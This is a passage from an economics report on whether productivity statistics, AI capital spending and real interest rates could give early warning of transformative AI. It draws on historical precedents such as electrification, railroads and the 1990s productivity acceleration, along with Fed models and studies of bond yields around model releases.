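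AI could still have contributed before the investment boom, since workers were already using chatbots. Money and Banking cites one estimate that people used AI in 1.3 to 5.4 percent of work hours in late 2024. If AI made those hours 25 percent more productive, it would have raised output per hour by a total of 0.3 to 1.4 percent in the two years after ChatGPT appeared. A gain at the low end would be hard to notice in aggregate data, but one at the high end could explain a good part of the acceleration.

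Roytburg reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Kevin Warsh expect much larger productivity gains from AI soon, enough to push prices down and ease concern about the $40 trillion federal debt. In November, Warsh described faster growth with stable employment as one of three scenarios the Fed was studying, according to International Business Times' *AI Could Boost US Economy Or Cost Americans Jobs* (2026). The others included job losses and falling stock prices.

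Warsh's colleagues are more cautious. *Fed's Jefferson says AI boosting inflation, productivity impact possible 'in the future'* (Schneider, 2026) quotes Vice Chair Philip Jefferson as saying that the AI buildout is raising demand and inflation, and that any relief from higher productivity is still to come. The optimists and the cautious officials disagree mostly about the next few years, and the existing figures cannot show who is right.

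### Why productivity can lag behind technology

In 1987, Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Economists call this the Solow paradox. Computers had been spreading since the 1970s, yet productivity growth stayed low for more than 20 years and recovered only in the late 1990s.

In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David described electricity as a precedent. Power stations opened in New York and London in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors still accounted for less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in US factories. They took roughly another two decades to reach half. At first, factory owners replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the old system of shafts and belts. The big gains came after they gave each machine its own motor, which let them arrange machines in the order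 of the work and build lighter, single-story factories.

A similar pattern appears within individual firms. World Commerce Review's *What will AI mean for the labour market?* cites evidence that manufacturers adopting a new technology tend to lose productivity at first, because adjustment is costly. Those that survive this period later make larger gains.

Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argue that official statistics exaggerate this initial dip. Firms adopting a new technology spend heavily on training, software and new ways of working. Statisticians count the hours this takes but miss much of what it produces, because the result is an intangible asset that no one sells. Measured productivity therefore falls or stagnates at first and rises later, a pattern the three economists call the productivity J-curve.

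Suppose a company has 100 employees who each produce one unit a year. For three years, five of them stop their usual work to reorganize the company around AI. Measured output falls from 100 to 95, although the company is creating an asset worth five units a year. The five then return to their old jobs, and the new methods add three units to annual output. Measured output rises 8.4 percent, from 95 to 103, but the true gain is only 3 percent. Measured TFP is also too high then, because statisticians leave the asset out of the company's capital.

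The error in measured growth for the whole economy depends mainly on how fast this hidden investment is growing. If it starts at 2 percent of output and grows by 25 percent a year, official figures understate output growth by a little less than half a percentage point. Much larger errors are hard to sustain. To make true growth of 10 percent look like 2 percent, hidden investment would have to rise from nothing to a fifth of output in three years.

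The J-curve is also difficult to disprove from productivity data alone, because it is consistent with both weak growth, while firms are still investing, and strong growth, once they begin to benefit. Money and Banking rightly warns against treating weak productivity growth as evidence that AI itself is advancing slowly, but such growth isn't evidence of fast progress either.

Future delays may also be shorter than past ones. Factory owners had to work out for themselves how to use electric motors, whereas AI capable of most human work could do much of the reorganizing. The lag between AI's abilities and measured productivity might then shrink just as AI became transformative.

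### The acceleration of the 1990s

Economists were slow to notice the productivity acceleration that began around 1995. In 1997 Alan Blinder, a former vice chair of the Fed, still put trend growth at 1.1 percent, in line with the average of the previous 23 years.

Alan Greenspan, then chair of the Fed, suspected that the official productivity figures were too low. Companies were reporting healthy profits and raising pay, yet prices were rising slowly. If hourly pay rises by 4 percent and prices by 1.5 percent while profit margins hold steady, productivity must be growing by about 2.5 percent, provided that other costs rise in line with prices. According to a speech by St. Louis Fed president Musalem (2026), *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality*, Greenspan's Fed recognized the acceleration in productivity and did not raise interest rates even as the economy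 seemed to be growing faster than it could sustain.

Greenspan's reasoning, applied to current data, doesn't point to hidden productivity growth. Over the year to the third quarter of 2026, labor costs per unit of output rose by 2.4 percent, while the BLS figures for real pay imply that consumer prices rose by about 3.5 percent. Because prices rose faster than labor costs, companies could widen their margins without hidden productivity growth.

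Most forecasters were slower than Greenspan. *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth* (Edge, Laubach and Williams, 2004) collects estimates of long-run productivity growth that forecasters published at the start of each year. The table shows them in percent a year.

| Year published | Congressional Budget Office | Council of Economic Advisers | Survey of Professional Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
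| 1995 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 1997 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 1998 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 1999 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 2000 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| 2001 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 2002 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.2 |

Economists now date the acceleration in productivity to the mid-1990s, but two of the three estimates were lower in early 1997 than in 1995. The largest increases came in 2000, shortly before a recession. Forecasters had been just as slow to recognize the earlier slowdown. Productivity growth fell in 1973, yet the Council's estimate was still 2.1 percent in 1978 and fell to 1.5 percent only in 1979.

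Edge and colleagues found that a simple rule describes these forecasts very well:

new estimate = old estimate + 0.115 × (latest annual growth − old estimate)

If growth rises from 1.5 to 3 percent and stays there, the estimate reaches only 1.67 percent after one year and takes about six years to get halfway to the new rate. Adjusting this slowly is reasonable when most surprises are temporary, but the rule gives a huge surprise the same weight as a small one. After a year of 10 percent growth, it would raise the estimate only to about 2.5 percent, and people would presumably abandon the rule at that point.

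Statistical models can detect a change in trend sooner. In *Tracking Productivity in Real Time* (2006), Kahn and Rich assumed that the economy switches between a high-growth state, with trend productivity growth of 2.9 percent, and a low-growth state, with 1.3 percent. Their model estimates the probability of being in each. With only the data available at the time, it would have given a preliminary sign of the 1990s acceleration within a year and a conclusive one within two. Most economists accepted the change only during the 2001 recession, when productivity growth stayed fairly strong.

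Much of the model's speed in detecting a change comes from two other series, real hourly pay and consumer spending per hour worked, which should follow the same long-run trend as productivity. In a more technical paper, Kahn and Rich found that productivity data alone did not give enough evidence to identify a change. Adding stock prices mostly made the estimates more volatile.

The model's later record also shows how hard it is to identify a false alarm. In the third quarter of 2005, it began to signal a return to low growth, largely because real pay was growing slowly. After BLS revised pay growth upward, the model's probability of low growth fell below 5 percent, and Kahn and Rich called the episode a false alarm. But the Cleveland Fed's *Is High Productivity Growth Returning?* (2025), which updates the model, dates the start of a long slowdown to 2005, so the original warning was right.

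This method might work poorly for transformative AI. It relies on pay keeping up with productivity in the long run, but pay would fall behind if AI pushed the labor share down. Weak pay growth could then make the model underestimate an acceleration. The model also has only two states, so it might give high growth a probability near 1 without distinguishing a trend of 3 percent from one of 10 percent.

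### Business cycles and shifts between industries

Productivity usually falls in recessions and rises sharply early in recoveries. One reason is that firms keep workers they don't currently need because replacing them later would be expensive, a practice called labor hoarding. If output falls by 4 percent in a recession and hours by only 2 percent, productivity falls by about 2 percent. If output then rises by 4 percent and hours by 1 percent, productivity grows by about 3 percent, even though the technology hasn't changed.

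Firms can also get more output from the same equipment by using it more intensively, for example by adding a night shift, and the increase appears in ordinary TFP figures as higher efficiency. In 2000 the economist Robert Gordon attributed about half of the 1990s acceleration to such cyclical effects and much of the rest to the information technology sector. Other researchers found that the gains had spread to industries that invested in the technology, and strong productivity growth during the 2001 recession counted against the cyclical explanation.

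Correcting for the cycle requires an estimate of the output gap, the difference between actual output and what the economy can sustain. Money and Banking compared early estimates of the gap with current ones for 111 quarters since 1993. The two estimates differed by an average of 1.2 percentage points, and in 21 quarters one showed output above its sustainable level while the other showed it below. The errors also lasted for years, so averaging over several quarters would not remove them.

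The AI boom may create a cyclical rise in productivity, because building data centers adds to demand long before the centers help anyone work more efficiently. Consumer demand is strong too, with spending growing at an annual rate of 3.8 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026). Firms that met this demand with their existing staff and equipment would show higher productivity whether or not they used AI.

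Shifts between industries can have the same effect. Suppose 90 percent of hours are in industries that produce $100 an hour and 10 percent in industries that produce $40, for an average of $94. If the second group cuts its hours in half, the average rises by 3 percent to almost $97, even though no industry has become more productive. Closures of restaurants, hotels and shops raised the average this way in 2020. The Cleveland Fed found that volatile pandemic data gave its model some indication of a higher trend in 2021, but that this indication had largely disappeared by 2022.

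Shifts between industries can also hide progress, consistent with the weak-link argument. Musalem notes that when one sector becomes more productive, workers and capital often move to complementary sectors with lower productivity.

Estimates of whether the trend has changed depend heavily on the measure of productivity. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026), using data through the end of 2025, puts the probability of a high-growth period at 57 percent based on labor productivity, but at only 21 percent based on TFP adjusted for how intensively firms use their workers and equipment. The estimates probably differ because firms have given workers more equipment and software without yet becoming much more efficient overall.

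Using Kahn and Rich's approach, the Cleveland Fed estimated a probability of 41 percent with data through the third quarter of 2024. By the first quarter of 2026, the approach gave 25 percent, according to Musalem. Much of the earlier estimate was due to a revision of the national accounts that raised average productivity growth since late 2019 by only 0.21 percentage points a year, and raised pay and consumption growth by more.

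The San Francisco Fed considers the 1990s some reason for optimism. When it reran its model using only data through 1997, both probabilities were rising and labor productivity gave the stronger signal, as it does now. But this is one precedent, and the probabilities from both models have sometimes risen without a lasting acceleration following.

### How long would detection take?

A rough calculation shows how detection time depends on the size of the change. Suppose trend growth was 1.5 percent and then jumps to a new rate. An average over n quarters has a standard error equal to the standard deviation of quarterly growth divided by the square root of n. For the increase to equal two standard errors, an observer needs:

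number of quarters = (2 × standard deviation / increase in trend growth)²

Kahn and Rich put the standard deviation of annualized quarterly growth from 1947 to 2006 at nearly 4 percentage points. The table uses 4 and assumes that fluctuations are independent from quarter to quarter.

| New trend growth rate | Increase | Quarters needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 percent | 1 point | 64 |
| 3 percent | 1.5 points | 29 |
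| 5 percent | 3.5 points | 6 |
| 10 percent | 8.5 points | 1 |

A repeat of the 1990s acceleration would therefore take about seven years to detect. The table probably overstates the delay for small changes, because some quarterly swings cancel out within a year. Edge and colleagues report that the standard deviation of annual growth is about as large as the shifts of the 1970s and 1990s, or roughly 1.5 percentage points. On that basis, detecting a shift of the same size would take four years, or 16 quarters. Kahn and Rich's figure of two years depends on additional evidence from pay and consumption.

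Two standard errors is a fairly lenient threshold. Even so, after the number of quarters in the table, the observed average would still have about an even chance of falling short of it. Raising the chance of detection to about 84 percent would take 64 quarters if the new trend were 3 percent and two quarters if it were 10 percent.

A second quarter would also help rule out false alarms. If growth is normally distributed around 1.5 percent, it will exceed 9.5 percent by chance about once every 11 years. Two such quarters in a row would almost never happen by chance, although a rebound from a deep recession could produce them. Given the release lags, a jump to 10 percent on January 1 would first show in full in early August, and confirmation would arrive in November.

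Under the same assumptions, the latest reading of 3.6 percent growth in one quarter is only about 1.14 times as likely if the trend is 3 percent as if it is 1.5 percent. An observer who began with Musalem's 25 percent probability of high growth should therefore raise it only to about 27 percent. The reading is a third as likely if the trend is 10 percent as if it is 1.5 percent, so it is mild evidence against very rapid growth.

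A sudden jump in growth is the easiest case to detect, but AI would more plausibly raise growth in stages as firms adopted it. If trend growth rose steadily from 1.5 percent by one percentage point a year, average growth since the acceleration began would take 16 quarters to exceed the old trend by two standard errors. By then trend growth would already be 5.5 percent, well above any sustained rate in the postwar record.

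## Does investment move first?

Companies have to build data centers before they can sell AI services from them, so investment should rise before output and productivity. The amount they spend also gives some idea of how much business they expect. The Federal Reserve (2026) describes heavy investment ahead of measurable productivity gains as characteristic of general-purpose technologies, which are eventually used throughout the economy, as electricity was. Spending is also reported sooner than productivity. The largest AI investors had reported their third-quarter spending by 30 October 2026, months before the first TFP estimate for that quarter.

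### From spending to productivity

*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) uses capital spending to estimate the growth that would justify it. The paper adds up spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, which was flat in 2022 and 2023 and then rose sharply.

| | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | 2027 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
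| Spending, $ billion | 155 | 226 | 381 | 755 | 1,090 |
| Percent of US GDP | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| Percent of US private fixed investment | 3.3 | 4.3 | 7.1 | 13.7 | 19.2 |

For comparison, telecommunications investment peaked at about 1.5 percent of GDP in the late 1990s. The percentages are approximate because the companies report worldwide spending.

The model divides the economy into an AI sector and everything else. Companies add capital until the last dollar earns just enough to cover depreciation and the return investors require. If productivity in the AI sector rises by a factor of m, more capital becomes worth having, and companies expand until their capital stock is also m times as large. Growth in the capital stock therefore measures the rise in productivity.

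Wachter and Wachter assume that AI capital loses 25 percent of its value each year and that the $155 billion spent in 2022 only replaced these losses. The original stock was therefore 155/0.25, or $620 billion. Spending from 2024 to 2027 comes to $2,452 billion, about 3.95 times that stock. It has to cover one year's depreciation on the old stock, the expansion itself, and three years' depreciation on the larger stock:

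0.25 + (m − 1) + 3 × 0.25 × m = 3.95

The solution is m = 2.7. The AI sector starts at about 3 percent of output, so a 2.7-fold rise in that sector alone raises GDP by only about 5 percent.

The model's larger growth figures come from assuming a 50 percent chance of another productivity jump of the same size in 2029, and the same chance again in 2030.

| Scenario | Further jumps | Probability | AI share of output | Addition to GDP by 2030 |
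|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | None | 25 percent | 8.0 percent | 5.4 percent |
| Transformative | One | 50 percent | 19.0 percent | 19.7 percent |
| Singularity | Two | 25 percent | 38.7 percent | 58.2 percent |

The paper's introduction gives about 40 percent for the highest scenario, but its abstract and detailed results give 58 percent, the figure in the table. Over seven years, 58 percent comes to about 7 percent a year on top of ordinary growth, which would be extraordinary but far short of explosive growth.

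### What the result depends on

The spending data support only the 5 percent figure. Any higher figure depends on the two later jumps, and Wachter and Wachter chose 50 percent because it represents maximum uncertainty.

The factor of 2.7 depends on managers being right, because the method identifies the productivity gain they believe has occurred. They could all be too optimistic. Their companies could also be competing for the same customers, with each building for a larger market share than they can all win. Separate calculations for each company give factors from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* calls the spending a good measure of AI firms' beliefs but notes that the growth figures require many further assumptions.

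Companies may also be investing in the hope of a future breakthrough. In the model, raising the chance of another jump from near zero to 50 percent makes companies want 78 percent more capital before productivity has improved. Wachter and Wachter exclude this effect from their estimate by assuming that nobody anticipates the higher odds until 2028, which they admit is unrealistic. If some current spending is a bet on future breakthroughs, the gain so far is smaller than 2.7. An observer who sees only total investment cannot tell how much of it is such a bet and how much is a response to a breakthrough that has already happened.

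Other inputs matter less than one might expect. The 2027 figure makes up 44 percent of the four-year total and is an estimate, because no company had issued formal guidance. If spending stayed at $755 billion in 2027, the formula would still give a factor of 2.4. Depreciation of 15 percent instead of 25 would give 2.2. Excluding Amazon's warehouses and other non-AI assets would raise the factor. If those assets accounted for half of spending in 2022, and spending on them stayed at the same dollar amount each year since, the factor would be about 4.4.

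### Spending in late 2026

Spending has kept up with the forecast. Fitzgerald (2026) reports in *Follow the CAPEX* that the four companies other than Oracle spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84 percent more than a year earlier. They plan to spend $720 to $740 billion over the full year, up from about $640 billion planned in January. With the $65 billion that Wachter and Wachter expected from Oracle, the five-company total would be around $795 billion. That is still about 2.4 percent of GDP, because GDP is also larger than they assumed.

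The companies expect to spend more in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks the four together could spend a trillion dollars. The research firm TrendForce forecasts that nine American and Chinese companies will spend over $1.5 trillion that year, up from $957 billion in 2026, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*.

The four companies' combined free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and capital spending, fell by 70 percent in a year to $62 billion. In the third quarter it was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta. Investing when cash is tighter is stronger evidence of what managers believe, but it also makes the boom more dependent on lenders and shareholders. Supply delays affect the spending figures too. Microsoft cut its planned spending by $5 billion because suppliers were late delivering capacity.

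### Has total investment left its normal range?

AI spending is a small part of total investment, and investment's share of GDP has hardly changed during the AI boom. Private fixed investment, which excludes inventories, was 17.9 percent of GDP in 2022, before the boom, and 17.7 percent in 2025, according to BEA's *Shares of gross domestic product* (2026). The 2025 share is ordinary for the period since 1947, in which the low was 14.0 percent in 2010 and the high was 19.9 percent in 1979.

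One reason is that less AI spending happens in the United States than the company totals suggest. *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP*, a June 2026 analysis by the research group Epoch AI, counts US data-center construction, networking equipment and computer spending above its earlier trend. Together these came to about 0.8 percent of GDP in the first quarter of 2026, while all computing infrastructure came to about 1.5 percent.

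Investment in business structures and housing has also weakened. The BEA reports that business structures fell from 3.0 percent of GDP in the first quarter of 2025 to 2.7 percent a year later, even though that category includes data centers. Housing investment shrank at an annual rate of 3.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, which Rainey attributes to competition from data centers. Business equipment, however, rose from 5.1 percent of GDP in 2024 to 5.3 percent in 2025, according to the BEA.

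Axios' *Quantifying the AI boom crowding-out effect* (2026) reports that economists at Goldman Sachs think this displacement is real but smaller than many people assume. Profit margins on data-center construction are more than twice those on other projects, which draws builders and equipment away from them. AI companies' heavy borrowing has also raised other firms' borrowing costs, but only by about 0.05 percentage points, enough to reduce their investment by perhaps $10 billion. If these estimates are right, most of the weakness in non-AI investment has other causes.

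Total fixed investment may now be starting to rise as a share of GDP. Business fixed investment reached 14.1 percent of GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from 13.8 percent a year earlier, according to BEA. In the first estimate for the third quarter, it grew at an annual rate of 12.7 percent while GDP grew at 3.4 percent. If investment prices and overall prices rose at the same rate, that pace would add about 0.3 percentage points to the ratio each quarter. Even if housing's share stopped falling, total fixed investment would take nearly two years at that pace to rise from its 2025 share past its 1979 record.

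A normal investment ratio would not rule out a transformation, because growth could still be very fast if the capital-output ratio fell far enough.

Higher spending also does not always mean more capacity. Brightman (2026), of the investment firm Research Affiliates, estimates that more than half of the big AI investors' 2026 spending replaces obsolete hardware. Maintaining equipment worth 4 percent of GDP takes annual investment of 1 percent of GDP if the equipment loses a quarter of its value each year, but only 0.28 percent if it loses 7 percent. A shift toward chips, which lose value quickly, can therefore raise the ratio of investment to GDP without making the capital stock grow faster.

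### Why imported chips don't raise GDP

Suppose a US company imports $10 million of servers. Investment rises by $10 million, but GDP doesn't change, because statisticians subtract imports to remove the foreign production counted in investment. If the company also pays an American builder $3 million for a building to house the servers, that spending raises GDP.

Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) finds that in the third quarter of 2026, investment in computers and software added roughly as much to growth as imports of computers and chips subtracted. This comparison excludes data-center construction, so the AI boom may still have raised GDP directly.

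Calculations that leave out imports can make the economy look far more dependent on AI than it is. Economist Jason Furman found that information processing equipment and software accounted for 92 percent of US growth in the first half of 2025, according to AI, Data & Analytics Network's *Data center investment drives US economy growth*. He thought that without the boom, interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower, and growth in other sectors might have made up about half of the loss. Subtracting imported equipment would reduce AI's contribution further.

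Imported equipment raises investment but not output, so the US investment ratio can rise before any new capacity produces anything. That early rise is useful in a leading indicator, but the ratio would rise just as much if the imported servers later stood idle.

### Railways and telecoms

Wachter and Wachter consider the US railroads the closest precedent. Track grew from about 9,000 miles in 1850 to 164,000 in 1890 and peaked at 254,000 in 1916. Owners abandoned about 63 percent of the peak mileage, but mostly decades later, after cars and highways had taken the traffic. Many railroads went bankrupt after the financial panics of 1873 and 1893, yet the tracks stayed in use. Investors' losses are therefore poor evidence that a technology has failed.

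Income per person rose 2.8-fold between 1850 and 1910, which Wachter and Wachter cite as evidence that the gains were real. But that is only 1.7 percent a year, so an observer who took the railroad boom as a sign of explosive growth would have raised a false alarm.

The telecom boom is a better test because national accounts cover it. Fixed investment rose from 16.8 percent of GDP in 1995 to 19.4 percent in 2000, then fell to 17.5 percent by 2002. Companies had laid far more fiber-optic cable than customers needed, and several large operators went bankrupt. But the faster productivity growth that began around 1995 continued after the boom ended.

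Total investment was not an early indicator of that improvement. The ratio did not exceed its 1980 and 1981 level of 18.8 percent until 1999, four years after productivity accelerated. Until then, its rise looked like a normal recovery from the low investment of the early 1990s. Other peaks would have been misleading. The record of 19.9 percent came in 1979, during the long productivity slowdown, and the 2006 peak of 19.1 percent came just before the financial crisis.

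AI spending alone is a more sensitive indicator. The investment firm Vanguard shows AI investment rising by about 1.1 percentage points of GDP in under four years, generally more steeply than in four earlier investment cycles. But there are too few past cases to estimate reliably how often a boom this steep leads to a transformation.

### The fall in AI shares

Investors' expectations worsened sharply in autumn 2026. On 5 November, two days after US midterm voters backed limits on data centers, the S&P 500 stock index fell 4.4 percent (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*). Oreskovic (2026), in *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid*, writes that investors feared the data-center boom would end prematurely.

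An index of chip companies fell as much as 11.2 percent that day, according to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026). The cost of insuring the debt of CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing capacity, rose to a record. UBS analysts estimated that construction pauses could put about 30 percent of the US data-center capacity expected in 2028 at risk. Nvidia fell another 7.4 percent on 4 December amid doubts that AI revenue could cover the industry's infrastructure costs, according to EconoTimes' *AI Revenue Questions Accompany Nearly 2% Nasdaq Composite Drop* (2026).

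The largest companies were promising higher spending in 2027 a week before the November fall. The votes concerned construction and gave no new information about what AI can do. If local opposition blocks new data centers, investment could fall while the technology keeps improving, and an observer watching only investment would miss the improvement.

Wachter and Wachter also use share prices in their long-run forecast, but the result depends mainly on an assumed required return of 8 percent. For the years after 2030, they infer a chance of about 4 percent a year of another productivity jump, based on the gap between that return and the S&P 500's dividend yield, which was 1.06 percent in May 2026. If share prices halved and dividends stayed the same, the inferred chance would fall only from 4.1 to 3.5 percent.

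### Telling a bubble from a transformation

Revenue per dollar of capital is a more direct test. If AI has become more productive, existing data centers should earn more at first, and the ratio should return to its old level as companies build new ones. In a bubble, capital grows faster than revenue, so the ratio falls and stays low. But unfinished data centers earn nothing, so the ratio can also dip during a sound expansion.

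The model also gives a rough earnings target. AI capital has to earn 40 percent of its value each year, 25 percent to cover depreciation and 15 percent to pay investors. On Wachter and Wachter's figures, the five companies' AI capital would reach about $1.4 trillion by the end of 2026. It would need to earn about $570 billion a year after wages, electricity and other running costs, roughly $325 billion more than at the end of 2023.

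The evidence so far is mixed. Microsoft's annualized AI revenue was $37 billion in early 2026, up 123 percent from a year earlier, while its quarterly capital spending rose 84 percent. For the wider industry, Allianz Research finds a gap of nearly 46 percent between growth in AI investment and growth in sales, compared with 32 percent during the 2001 telecom bust, according to a summary by Edward Conard. Conard also reports that the price of AI output has fallen by more than 90 percent since 2023, while total spending on it has roughly doubled in the past year. Customers are evidently using much more AI, but that won't justify the investment unless revenue catches up.

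Some of that revenue may also come from within the industry. CoreWeave sells computing capacity to other AI companies, and suppliers, chiefly Nvidia, finance part of its equipment purchases. A useful test would count only sales to customers outside the AI industry, since sales between AI companies could rise throughout a bubble.

AI spending could later fall even if the boom was not a bubble. In Wachter and Wachter's moderate scenario, investment eventually drops to $441 billion a year, less than half of their 2027 estimate, because companies have finished responding to a real but one-time productivity gain. Spending would also fall after a bubble, but revenue per dollar of capital would be much lower than in this scenario. With one further productivity jump, investment settles at about $1.2 trillion a year, and with two it reaches $3.2 trillion.

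## Do interest rates give earlier warning?

The real interest rate can move as soon as savers and borrowers change their expectations, before anyone has built anything. It depends on everyone who saves or borrows, while spending on data centers reflects what a few companies expect from AI. Yields on inflation-protected Treasury bonds are available every trading day and don't get revised afterward. But these yields reflect beliefs about AI only indirectly, and economists disagree about whether good news about AI should push them up or down.

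### From beliefs to rates

People who expect to be much richer in ten years have little reason to save, because an extra dollar will matter less to them then. People who fear that AI will kill everyone within ten years also have little reason to save. Either belief leaves fewer people willing to lend and more who want to borrow, so lenders can demand a higher rate. Economists call the standard formula the Ramsey rule:

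real interest rate = impatience + yearly risk of death + expected consumption growth / elasticity of intertemporal substitution

Impatience is the rate at which people discount the future simply because it is later. The relevant risk of death is one that everyone shares, such as human extinction. The elasticity of intertemporal substitution measures how readily people move spending from one year to another when the interest rate changes. It is unrelated to the elasticity between capital and labor.

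Suppose impatience is 1 percent, nobody fears extinction and the elasticity is 1. With expected growth of 2 percent, the real rate is 3 percent. If expected growth rises to 10 percent, the rate rises by 8 points to 11 percent. The increase would be 16 points with an elasticity of 0.5 and 4 points with an elasticity of 2. A 1 percent yearly risk of extinction adds 1 point whatever the elasticity.

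Yields on long-term bonds can rise years before growth does. If investors were certain that growth would stay at 2 percent for five years and then jump to 10 percent, the ten-year real rate would immediately rise by about 4 percentage points. If they gave the jump only a 20 percent chance, the rate would rise by about 0.7 points.

Even the most extreme scenarios have a limited effect on interest rates when investors think them unlikely. A bond would be worthless to investors if AI killed them, and almost worthless if AI gave them everything they wanted. A 20 percent chance of either outcome within ten years cuts the value of a ten-year bond by at most 20 percent, which raises its yield by at most about 2.2 points. A 10 percent chance adds at most 1.1 points. Investors could take transformative AI seriously without pushing real rates outside their historical range.

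### Evidence from growth forecasts

*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) proposed using long-term real interest rates to forecast when transformative AI will arrive. Several earlier studies had found little connection between growth and real rates. Chow and co-authors attribute this to poor measurement, since those studies typically estimated expected inflation from past inflation. Chow and co-authors instead measured real rates using yields on inflation-linked bonds and, for a larger sample, ordinary bond yields minus the inflation professional forecasters expected. The survey data they used cover 89 countries.

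They then compared ten-year real rates with forecasters' expectations of growth over the same ten years. When expected growth was 1 percentage point higher, real rates were 0.2 to 1 point higher, depending on the data and method, and 0.53 points higher on average. At that average, a rise in expected growth from 2 to 10 percent would add about 4 points to the real rate, about half as much as in the example with an elasticity of 1.

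The link between expected growth and real interest rates is consistent but weak. Changes in expected growth explain at most 10 percent of the variation in changes in real rates, so other influences usually matter more. The sample also leaves out cases in which expected GDP growth moved by more than half a percentage point between surveys, so applying the result to a jump of 8 points extrapolates far beyond the data.

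The evidence on fear of death is more indirect, because it concerns individuals' own life expectancy rather than a risk that everyone shares. After a new AIDS treatment raised life expectancy in Malawi, people there saved more, as the theory predicts.

At the end of 2022, the US ten-year real rate was 1.6 percent. Based on the historical relationship, that would predict growth of 2.6 percent a year over the next decade. Chow and colleagues admit that this takes the relationship "far too seriously", but they conclude that such rates are incompatible with AI raising growth above 30 percent within ten years. In the January 2023 post that became the paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish noted that 30- to 50-year real rates were low too. They argued that either transformative AI was unlikely for decades or markets were badly underestimating it. The low rates showed that investors were not confident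 of an early transformation, but investors could still have seen a 5 percent chance of one within ten years, since that would add at most half a point to the ten-year rate.

Share prices are harder to interpret than interest rates. Faster growth could raise companies' future profits, but it would also raise interest rates, which would reduce what those profits are worth today. Extinction would make shares worthless, and the company that builds transformative AI may not be listed on a stock exchange.

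### Bond yields around model releases

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) studies how investors react to news about AI. The July 2026 version examines 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. It tracks US government bond yields from 30 trading days before each release to 30 trading days after.

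Bond yields fell around the model releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Yields on inflation-protected bonds fell too, so lower expected inflation cannot be the whole explanation. The decline began 10 to 15 trading days before the releases, possibly because some outsiders had early access to the models.

Andrews and Farboodi also sorted the releases by how forecasts changed on Metaculus, a forecasting website. The median forecast date for the arrival of general AI moved earlier around 17 of the releases, and yields fell significantly. The date moved later around the other 13, and yields showed no significant change. With randomly chosen dates, the probability of a result as extreme as the one for the 17 releases was 0.7 percent using a window of 15 days on each side and 4 percent using the 30-day window. A second test,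 which allows for labs reacting to one another's releases, gave 3 and 12 percent.

According to the Ramsey rule, good news about growth should have raised yields. In a simple model based on the same logic, the average release lowered either expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or the yearly probability of an extreme outcome (extinction or unlimited abundance) by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, the drop in probability adds up to almost 3 points, so investors would have had to start with a yearly probability of at least 3 percent. By the Ramsey rule, that would have put the real rate well above the actual 1.6 percent. Andrews and Farboodi call the model's assumptions implausible and consider other explanations.

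The size of the effect is also uncertain, because the windows overlap heavily and contain a lot of other news. In *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) used windows of only three days around 26 releases to study the natural rate, the short-term real rate that investors expect once temporary disturbances have passed. Across those windows, the natural rate fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points, or about 0.01 points per release. Short windows reduce the influence of other news but miss any reaction that comes early. Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around those of models that anyone can download, so the total effect of AI news may be small.

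The direction of the change in interest rates is a bigger problem for early warning than its size, because an observer waiting for rates to rise could miss the signal if growing belief in transformative AI pushes them down.

### Why safe rates might stay low

In March 2026 Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations had not shown up in interest rates, according to the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). One possible explanation is that bond traders haven't thought much about AI, but at least some large investors have studied the question. PIMCO's *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates* finds no consistent evidence that AI developments have raised rates. PIMCO sells bond funds, which gain when rates fall, so it isn't a neutral observer, but it is clearly aware of the issue.

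Investors who foresee a transformation may also be unable to profit from it. If the real rate rose from 3 to 7 percent, a ten-year bond that makes a single payment at the end would lose about a third of its value, so betting against such bonds would pay well once other investors also saw the transformation coming. But if they were convinced only after AI had made everyone rich, the winnings would arrive when money mattered least, and if AI caused human extinction, nobody would be alive to collect them. People who expect to be rich could borrow and spend now without waiting for other investors to agree, but few can borrow much against income they only hope to earn.

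The Ramsey rule treats the economy as one person, which may be misleading if AI's gains go to a few people. If shareholders get rich while buyers of safe bonds expect lower wages, those buyers have more reason to save. The economist Caleb Maresca has modeled this, as summarized in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). In his model, growth rises from 2 to 11 percent, but the safe rate falls to near zero. Ricardo Caballero reaches a similar result by assuming that the wealthy save more of their gains. In an earlier model by Maresca (2025), households instead race to accumulate wealth before AI arrives, and their expectations push rates up well before any breakthrough.

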